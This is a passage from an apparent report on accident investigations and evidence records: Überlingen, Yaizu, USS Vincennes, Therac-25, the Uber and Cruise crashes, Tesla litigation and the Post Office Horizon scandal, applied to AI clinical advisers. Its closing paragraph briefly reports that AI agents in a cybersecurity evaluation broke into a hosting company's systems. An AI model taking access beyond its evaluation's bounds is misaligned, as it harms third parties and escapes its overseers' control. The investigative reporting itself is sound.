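Eurocontrol also tested a software change that engineers had developed before the accident. With the change, TCAS would have reversed its instructions once it was clear that both aircraft were descending, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had complied. The installed version could reverse an instruction only under strict conditions, such as an altitude difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and the BFU found that the encounter did not meet them. In principle, this is the same test as removing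 a guideline from an AI adviser's context window and running the adviser again.

### The causes beyond the cockpit

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend after a TCAS instruction to climb. If the BFU had stopped there, it would have attributed the accident to three or four people, all of whom it described as qualified for their work.

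The investigators also examined why an experienced crew followed a controller rather than TCAS. They found that ICAO's rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that national authorities, the manufacturer and airlines had repeated the confusion. The Tupolev operator's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. A table in the manual presented the "climb" instruction as a recommendation, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against it. The crew had learned about TCAS in training but had never practised with it in a simulator, because the company's simulators lacked it.

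The controller's instruction also came seven seconds before the one from TCAS, and the crew were already acting on it when they heard "climb". The BFU assumed that they would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had said nothing. This is probably right, but investigators can't confirm it from recordings.

The investigators found that problems in Zurich explained just as much about the accident. Two controllers were on the night shift, but management had for years tolerated one working while the other rested. Technicians were also changing the radar and telephone systems that night. Their work disabled the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft, which the controller did not know. The written instructions for the work did not explain what equipment he would lose.

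The Zurich controller was using two adjacent workstations with different radio frequencies, and was busy with a delayed Airbus. He tried seven times to telephone its destination airport, but the main lines were off and the backup system had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose warning system had worked, noticed the conflict two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich.

The BFU therefore also listed three systemic causes: the poor integration of TCAS into aviation's rules, the failure to keep every open workstation staffed, and the tolerance of single-person night shifts. It criticised the wording of Germany's own regulations as well as others', which was easier because it had not written them. Its report included an appendix with statements from parties that disagreed with it.

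The published detail also let others check the analysis. In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) first built an even more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller.

Others still assigned blame, although the safety investigation did not. In February 2004, three months before the final report, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company of negligent homicide. Annex 13 separates the safety investigation from revenge and prosecution but cannot prevent them.

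### The missing records in Zurich

The cockpit evidence was far better than the evidence from the control room. Zurich recorded the output of its main radar computer but not that of the backup, which the controller was using that night. The BFU could not replay exactly what had been on his screen or tell when he first read the paper strips that listed each flight's route.

The radar computer also sent an audible warning to the controller's workstation 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. The system did not log whether the warning was switched on. Staff ticked that off on a checklist instead, and no microphone recorded sounds at the workstation.

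To fill these gaps, the investigators interviewed the controller four times. According to the BFU, he answered every question, and his statements were an essential basis for its analysis. The case shows that an inquiry can depend heavily on a person who has good reason to fear its outcome, even when four flight recorders survive. It does not prove that protecting testimony makes people more honest, since it involves only one cooperative witness.

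As a result, the BFU recommended that air traffic units record background sounds at controllers' workstations, as cockpit microphones do for pilots. It also recommended that the Swiss authorities require equipment that could completely reconstruct a controller's display, including the settings and selections. An AI adviser's display log likewise lets investigators reconstruct what the user saw.

### What changed after Überlingen

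The BFU issued 19 recommendations, the most urgent one before its final report. On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, it asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller told them to do something else, unless complying was too dangerous. In July 2003 it asked the Swiss regulator to ensure that at least two controllers were always on active duty in Zurich. Later recommendations covered simulator training, telephone systems that reroute calls when the main lines fail, and a clear indication at the workstation when the conflict warning is unavailable.

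ICAO rewrote its rules and now tells pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, according to ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022). Europe and other regions also require a newer version of TCAS that can reverse its instructions in more situations. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

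Some crews still did not follow the rule after it was made clearer. In June 2011, two airliners came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew first followed TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum. Organisations that change a procedure after an incident need records from ordinary operations to find out whether people's behaviour has changed.

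### The warning from Japan

A controller and TCAS had also given conflicting instructions before Überlingen. On 31 January 2001, near the Japanese city of Yaizu, a controller cleared a Boeing 747 to climb through the path of a DC-10. When the controller realised the mistake, he or she told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

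The two aircraft, carrying 677 people, missed each other by an estimated 130 feet, about twice the height of a 747. The last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously, and threw a drinks cart into the space above the cabin ceiling.

The captain chose to descend because he could see the DC-10's vapour trail in clear air and judged that descending would take him clear of it. He also believed that the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. The investigators considered it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movement correctly by eye at that height and speed until the other aircraft is very close. The 747 passed below the DC-10 at 35,700 feet. The investigators calculated that it would have been at about 37,800 feet at the closest point if it had climbed as TCAS instructed.

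On the radio recording, investigators could hear the word "climb" from TCAS in the background as the pilot read back the instruction to descend. This proves that the warning was sounding in the cockpit at the time, but not that he took it in.

The facts were public well before the Überlingen collision. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) described the conflicting instructions in June 2001, and FlightGlobal covered them the same year. Fullbrook (2002) reported only after the collision that the Japanese investigators wanted ICAO to give TCAS precedence over controllers, and ICAO clarified its wording later still.

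The near miss happened seventeen months before the Überlingen collision and had already revealed the ambiguity in the rules. Nobody can show that a faster change would have saved the 71 people who died at Überlingen, because it would also have had to reach the Tupolev operator's manual and its crews. In a hospital, the equivalent of the near miss would be a pharmacist catching a 20 mg order before the patient receives it. That event deserves a review as much as the bleed does, and other hospitals with the same adviser need to hear about it within days rather than after the final report.

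The Japanese case also shows the limits of just culture. Prosecutors charged two of the controllers with professional negligence. A court acquitted them, but an appeal court convicted them and gave them suspended sentences, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. Controllers who followed the case would have learned that a mistake could lead to nearly a decade of legal trouble even if nobody died.

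### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. They were using Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, displays and weapons control.

The system had recorded its data on magnetic tape. The tapes show that the airliner took off at 10:17, climbed steadily and continuously sent a civilian identification code, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. Data from a nearby ship, USS Sides, matched. Yet members of the Vincennes crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. They also concluded that it was flying at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Captain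 Will Rogers judged it a threat and ordered his crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away.

The tapes were important because Aegis was an obvious possible cause of the shootdown. It had malfunctioned a month earlier, and sailors had repaired it on 6 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that Navy analysts received tapes from some of the ship's 21 recording tracks within days or weeks of the shootdown. By then the Pentagon was already backing away from its statement that the airliner had been as much as five miles outside its flight corridor. Officials had also believed that the airliner was sending a military code, and the official report rejected this too.

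Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry with a team of five naval officers, concluded in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the crew had misinterpreted correct data. He also found that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and apparently read the data to match. This is close to the reverse of automation bias, since the computer's data were right and people acted against them.

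Time's *Blaming men not machines* describes how blame moved from Aegis to its operators as the findings leaked. The official recommendations were less one-sided. Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy planned to modify the displays as well as test operators psychologically. The ship's consoles showed altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Even when the display is accurate, this can be hard to do correctly in a fight that lasts minutes.

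Senior officials decided that the mistakes did not amount to negligence and that Iran bore much of the responsibility, and they disciplined nobody. One officer had been criticized for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. A memorandum published with Fogarty's report states that an administrative censure should be withdrawn.

Critics disputed much of the wider account. In *Newsweek* in 1992, John Barry and Roger Charles accused the Navy of concealing that the Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters. ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, also places the ship there. Admiral William Crowe, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, acknowledged the ship's position, also in 1992. Others questioned whether the captain needed to pursue the gunboats. The airliner's altitude had no bearing on either point, so an inquiry could be right about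 the tapes and still omit important parts of the incident.

Investigators also could not determine from the tapes why more than one sailor reported a descent. The tapes stored the signals and data the equipment had processed, but not what a person read or understood. For that, investigators had to rely on interviews with people who had just helped to kill 290 civilians and knew their superiors would read the answers.

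The Navy was also investigating itself. Fogarty's report went up the chain of command to the Secretary of Defense for approval, and the published version had parts removed. Tapes from two ships support his findings about the crew's errors but, unlike the BFU's report on Überlingen, his report gave sceptics good reason to doubt everything they could not check.

### Therac-25

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe six massive radiation overdoses, some of them fatal, that the computer-controlled Therac-25 gave patients between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine was wrong each time, and its users had little reason to suspect it.

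In December 1985, a woman at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment. Her treatments continued, and nobody acknowledged that the treatment machine had malfunctioned until investigators understood later accidents.

The decisive case came in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator selected X-rays by mistake, quickly changed the entry to electrons, and started the treatment. The machine delivered an overdose, then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading that indicated an underdose. Operators were used to frequent, harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose. He died of his injuries months later.

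Engineers from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Three weeks after the first accident, it overdosed another patient and displayed the same message. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then repeated her keystrokes until they could produce "Malfunction 54" at will. They discovered that it appeared only if the operator corrected the entry fast enough, and that the manufacturer's engineers had been typing too slowly to trigger it.

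It helped Hager that the operator was still there and remembered what she had done. A time-stamped log of her keystrokes would have let the engineers repeat them at the same speed on their first visit, possibly before the machine injured the next patient. Leveson and Turner argued that designers should build audit trails into software from the start.

Investigators who stop at the first convincing explanation can miss a second fault. After one fault had been found in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, it overdosed another patient in Yakima in January 1987 because of a different error. A number in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and if the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine skipped a safety check.

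Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so there is also only partial information about how the company developed the software, managed the work and controlled its quality. The detailed account comes from two academics, Leveson and Turner, who worked from publicly available documents. They caution against treating the case as typical, because most computer-related accidents have come from gaps in the software's requirements rather than coding errors. A gap of this kind would be a document store with no requirement to withdraw old guidelines.

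### Patient-safety investigation in England

England has tried to bring aviation's approach into health care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023, investigates patient safety concerns nationally and does not determine blame or liability. The law prohibits it from disclosing what people tell it in an investigation except in limited circumstances, such as to address a serious and continuing safety risk or to comply with a High Court order. Staff can therefore explain a mistake to HSSIB with less fear that their words will appear in a disciplinary hearing. The patient's medical records stay with the hospital, and families and courts can still obtain them in the usual ways.

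HSSIB may not stay separate from the regulator. In 2025 the government announced a plan to move HSSIB's functions into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates English health care. Investigators would then work for a body whose oversight might have contributed to the incidents they investigate.

HSSIB examines only a few topics, and hospitals handle nearly all incidents themselves. They follow the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), which replaced an older system that required a formal investigation of every serious incident. Under PSIRF, a hospital plans in advance which events to investigate fully and which to handle in another way, such as a structured discussion among the staff involved, so it can put more effort into events from which it can learn something new. HSSIB's report on the framework found that staff were positive about its potential, according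 to HSSIB's *News, events and blog*.

If the anticoagulant case happened in England, the hospital would therefore probably review it first. The clinician's statements in that review would not have the legal protection that HSSIB can offer, and the hospital should tell the clinician this before the interview.

The published investigation closest to this subject is HSSIB's, from May 2026, which examined how hospitals buy and upgrade electronic prescribing systems and how they share what they learn from safety problems. Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS*, a law firm's summary, reports that national checks on whether organisations complied with digital safety standards were inadequate, and that arrangements for learning from safety problems were unreliable. Titcombe, who runs the charity Patient Safety Watch, adds that hospitals' systems varied widely and that no national framework set out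 core safety requirements.

These findings apply directly to an AI adviser that sends its recommendations to a prescribing system. One hospital might discover that the search index still contains superseded guidelines, and the next hospital to buy the same product might never hear about it. But HSSIB studied a national system of purchasing and assurance, and its report has no worked example of how to establish what an individual clinician saw, what the software recommended and why the clinician agreed.

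HSSIB is now investigating a more direct case, the use of AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes (ambient voice technology). A clinician has to accept or correct each draft, much as they would accept or reject advice. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes HSSIB's concern that ways of recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature enough to provide confidence. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

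HSSIB's *Building a safer future for patients* argues that nobody can understand the risks of AI by examining algorithms in isolation, and that investigators must look at how organisations buy, introduce and monitor it and how clinicians use it. The older cases support this. At Überlingen, TCAS worked as designed, and an investigation of the software alone would have found only that it lacked an improvement.

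### What the records settled

The table covers the four sets of accidents in which investigators tried to explain how particular people responded to a machine.

| Case | Advice or data | Records available | What they settled | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Error messages and a reading of too low a dose | Operators' memories, hospital accounts, partial company documents | How to reproduce the Tyler fault, once staff had repeated the keystrokes | Much about how the company developed and tested the software |
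| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Radar data on a climbing airliner | Aegis tapes, data from USS Sides, interviews | The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code | Why sailors reported a descent; whether the captain should have been in that fight |
| Yaizu, 2001 | "Climb" from TCAS, "descend" from the controller | Flight and radio recordings, pilots' statements | The warning sounded while the pilot was accepting the opposite instruction | Whether he took in the warning at that moment |
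| Überlingen, 2002 | "Climb" from TCAS, "descend" from the controller | Four flight recorders, TCAS data, radio and radar recordings, interviews | The order of events, and that TCAS had worked as designed | Exactly what the controller's screen displayed; what the crew would have done without his instruction |

### Where the comparison with language models fails

TCAS gives pilots only a few kinds of instruction, and a flight data recorder can show whether a pilot told to climb did so at the required rate. An AI adviser may give several recommendations in one answer, with conditions attached, and the clinician may follow only some of them. In the Nairobi trial, clinicians partly followed the advice in more than half of the cases that reviewers examined. Investigators therefore have to decide what would have counted as following such advice before they can ask why somebody accepted or rejected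 it.

The main lesson of Überlingen also does not carry over directly. The BFU concluded that pilots must always follow TCAS, because they have no better information in the seconds available and the instruction to the other aircraft is based on the assumption that they will comply. A clinician often has better information than an AI adviser and usually has time to check. If clinicians always had to follow the adviser, each wrong recommendation would become a wrong prescription. A hospital can apply a narrower lesson by deciding beforehand what staff should do when the adviser, the guideline and a senior colleague disagree, and by making sure that the manual, the training and the software all match that decision.

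TCAS is also certified equipment with a published specification. Eurocontrol's specialists could run its logic on the recorded data and confirm what it should have done. A language model has no specification that states what it should have said about the patient's dose, so investigators could not check a replay in the same way.

Finally, a midair collision is easier to notice than an injury caused by bad medical advice. A witness in Überlingen heard the explosions and telephoned, and a dozen BFU investigators worked on the case for almost two years. A bleed caused by bad advice may go unreported because it looks like any other bleed, and no hospital could investigate every doubtful recommendation as thoroughly as the BFU investigated the collision. The case of the woman in Yakima with the striped burn is a closer comparison than Überlingen. The staff who treated her could see her injury but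 did not connect it with the machine until patients at other hospitals had also received overdoses.

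## Reviews in which the operator controlled the evidence: road vehicles and the Post Office

At Überlingen, the accident investigators read all four flight recorders in their own laboratory within five days. People who investigate a self-driving car or an accounting system usually have to ask for the data, often from the company whose product may have caused the harm. Similarly, a patient's family would depend on the hospital for data about an AI adviser, and the hospital would depend on the adviser's provider.

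### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Tempe's police chief watched the car's video and told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

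The system's logs contradicted that impression. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, used them to reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
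|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; the label changes to "other", a stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", on a collision course; the car can no longer avoid her, and a one-second delay begins |
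| 0.2 | The delay ends; the car begins to slow down and sounds an alarm |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel, which switches the system off |

She braked less than a second after the impact.

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the NTSB's explanation that she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. Each time the system changed her label, it also discarded its record of her movement. According to the article *Blind Spot*, it therefore failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

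According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Uber told investigators that it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour. The company relied on the driver to intervene, but the alarm gave her only a fifth of a second to do so.

A camera inside the car recorded what Vasquez was doing, which the logs could not show. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the footage shows her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed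 the footage from the inward cameras, which could have warned them about the company's drivers before anyone died.

The investigators still depended on Uber for one important test. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That may be true, but Uber had revised the software after studying this crash. At Überlingen, by contrast, specialists from outside the manufacturer ran the simulations.

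Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She alone faced criminal charges for a death that the NTSB had attributed partly to Uber and partly to Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too. By Cruise's account, the software then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

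Cruise had video of the dragging when it met regulators the next day. It meant to play the full video at every meeting, but connection problems sometimes prevented this, according to Fortune (2024). Its staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, because they preferred to let the video "speak for itself". Some employees already knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who gave the briefings. Those colleagues found out while watching the video with officials, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) describes.

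According to Luu's abridgement of the later inquiry report, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) claimed that the video Cruise played showed only part of the accident and left out the dragging. Cruise believed it had shown the video in full. Officials could not check, because Cruise did not send them the video until the following weeks. If they had copied the file at the meeting and recorded how much of it was played, there would have been little to dispute.

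Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to write the inquiry report. The firm still blamed "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that Cruise had fixated on showing that a human driver caused the first collision. Cruise was right about that driver, but regulators also needed to know what its own car did next. On the most serious question, the firm concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish an intention to mislead, as ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports. Ten months later, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, so the law firm's report had understated Cruise's misconduct.

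The fines were small for a company of this size. California's utilities regulator could have sought $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). They settled on $112,500. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and the criminal case added $500,000. Losing its driverless permit, which the DMV suspended on 24 October 2023, hurt Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

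A hospital could make Cruise's mistake without withholding any files. If it sent a regulator the full 3,912-token context window from 12 March without pointing out the words "version 3", the regulator might well miss their significance. A duty to disclose should therefore require an organisation to state in words the most damaging facts it already knows.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

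Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, and much of the dispute concerned the car's data. Their lawyers said Tesla had hidden or lost data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla had maintained it did not have this material, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer. The car had also sent a copy to Tesla's servers shortly after the collision. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there.

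The two sides still disputed who was to blame after the data was recovered. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car had detected what was ahead and failed to warn McGee or stop. Tesla pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and said that no car made then or since would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive award, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks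 court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Business groups argued that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

The plaintiffs could check what Tesla told them only because the car's computer had survived outside Tesla's control. When an AI adviser runs on a provider's servers, there is no such computer for outsiders to examine. If the provider says it has no record of a request, a hospital can contradict it only if it has kept its own copy.

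### Event data recorders and Regulation 157

Most new cars have an event data recorder, a small memory that saves a few seconds of measurements when it detects a crash. US rules for these recorders cover speed, braking, the accelerator, seat belts and airbags. The recording period has traditionally been the five seconds before the crash, but in December 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted a rule to extend it to 20 seconds.

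A carmaker that fits such a recorder in the United States must make sure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. Federal law also treats the data as the property of the car's owner or lessee. An injured person's expert can therefore often read the recorder without the manufacturer's help, given the owner's consent or a court order. Neither rule gives the expert access to the camera footage or the internal logs of a driver-assistance system, which were the evidence that mattered in the Benavides case.

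An event data recorder also may not show whether a person or a computer was driving. To address this, UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without constant supervision, requires a separate data storage system. This system adds a timestamped entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The entry for switching off includes the reason, such as the driver taking the wheel. The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates with six months of use, and the system must protect them against manipulation.

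The crash in Tempe is a good test of what investigators can learn from each kind of record, although Regulation 157 did not apply to Uber's car.

| Question | Event data recorder | Regulation 157 storage | Uber's logs and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going? | Yes, if the impact triggered it | No | Yes |
| Was the computer driving? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| When did the driver take over? | Only indirectly, from the controls | Yes | Yes |
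| How did the software classify the pedestrian? | No | No | Yes |
| Where was the driver looking? | No | No | Yes |

The first answer is uncertain because a pedestrian may slow a heavy car too little to trigger the recorder.

With only the standardised records, investigators would have known that the computer was driving until 0.02 seconds before impact, but they could not have discovered the changing labels or the discarded tracking history. A hospital that recorded only the times its adviser was in use and whether the clinician pressed "accept" would be in the same position. The hospital could establish who acted, which matters for liability, but could not discover the superseded guideline from those records.

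### The Post Office and Horizon

In the British Post Office scandal, the records existed. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run branches as independent businesses under contract, had to make good any shortfall it showed. Faults in Horizon produced false shortfalls. Courts convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon's figures, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so the organisation that ran the branch network and relied on Horizon's figures also decided what the defence would see.

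Fujitsu kept a detailed audit store of what happened at each branch counter. The Post Office could ask for extracts, but its contract covered only a limited number each year. In many prosecutions, the Post Office never obtained the extracts or did not disclose them in full, and relied on summary reports or on the shortfall itself.

The difference between the Post Office's usual reports and Horizon's audit data could decide a case. In 2012, a sub-postmaster in Lepton, Yorkshire, questioned why Horizon showed that he had reversed a customer's bill payment. The usual reports made it look as if he had, but the audit data showed that Horizon had generated the reversal automatically after a communications failure. A person accused of theft on the basis of the usual reports would have had no reason to know that a better record existed.

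Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Some of the changes could look as though the sub-postmaster had made them. A hash chain would not have exposed entries inserted this way, because it would have protected them like any others. Investigators needed a log of Fujitsu's own access that identified who made each change.

Alan Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters took the Post Office to the High Court. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, which became central to the trial. Few defendants in a criminal court could have forced the disclosure of as much evidence as the group did. In March 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the contract did not make sub-postmasters automatically liable for every shortfall. In December he found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust",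 that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu could alter those accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because of failures of investigation and disclosure, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that the government had paid over £1.7 billion to 14,000 people by the end of September 2026.

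The Post Office had argued in its defence that Horizon handled enormous numbers of transactions reliably, so a shortfall in one branch most likely came from error or theft there. This was plausible as a statement about averages, but it could not show what had happened in a particular branch. The Post Office's present chair, Nigel Railton, has apologised and said that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). A Fujitsu executive told the public inquiry in 2024 that the company had known of bugs from an early stage, and apologised for its part in the prosecutions.

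That inquiry, under Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covers the harm to victims and their compensation, and finds a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of what happened to them. The remaining findings were still unpublished in June 2026, when Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reported that the inquiry would be sending warning letters to people it might criticise until at least the end of August. The headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* up to 1 December mention no further volume, but report that police are focusing on 15 suspects.

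### Who has to show that the computer was right

Until 2000, a party in an English criminal case had to show that a computer had been working properly before the court would admit a document produced by that computer. This could be easy to do, and in one shoplifting case a store detective's evidence about the tills was enough. Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out.

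A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the evidence needed to do so is usually inside the system. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. In practice, sub-postmasters still bore the burden of showing that the system was unreliable, which is a reason to doubt that repealing the presumption would be enough without better disclosure.

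Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, proposed that courts should admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged the system's reliability, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that the system was reliable. Judges could consider its security, its independent audits and how its operator dealt with errors. His amendment did not become law. The government objected that almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. That concern is fair for a text message whose contents nobody disputes, but the amendment would have admitted unchallenged evidence.

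The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the legal presumption about computer evidence in January 2025. The House of Lords returned to it in March 2026 and discussed a plan to use the Criminal Procedure Rules. One peer complained that this would leave the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Kidron asked how a person could challenge a fault without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A minister's letter quoted in the debate described stricter rules elsewhere, such as in France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. England had not changed the presumption by the time of that debate. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", as Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption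 on computer evidence* reports.

A clinician on trial over the anticoagulant dose could face the same difficulty. If the hospital's log wrongly recorded that the page had displayed a warning, the clinician would need the page's code, the display log and probably an expert to prove the log wrong. At the start of any dispute, the hospital should give both the clinician and the patient's family a complete copy of the record, the means to verify it and a list of known faults in the adviser.

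In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) published a proposed Rule 707 that would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness who said the same thing would have to meet Rule 702. It would exempt "simple scientific instruments". The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, objects that "machine-generated" covers far more than the machine learning that originally concerned the committee.

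The committee reviewed the proposal again on 7 May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The proposal cannot take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court and Congress must have time to consider it.

Even then, Rule 707 would probably not cover most of an advice record. A log entry offered to show that the adviser displayed "20 mg" is evidence of an event, and the existing authentication rules would apply. Rule 707 would matter if somebody offered, without an expert to explain it, an AI system's opinion that 20 mg was a safe dose or software's conclusion that version 3 had caused the error. The court would then have to examine how the software reached that conclusion, including how many replays it ran and whether it had tested the same model.

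## Investigations of language-model incidents so far

The fullest published investigation of a language-model incident concerns autonomous agents being tested, not advisers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated, as did two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

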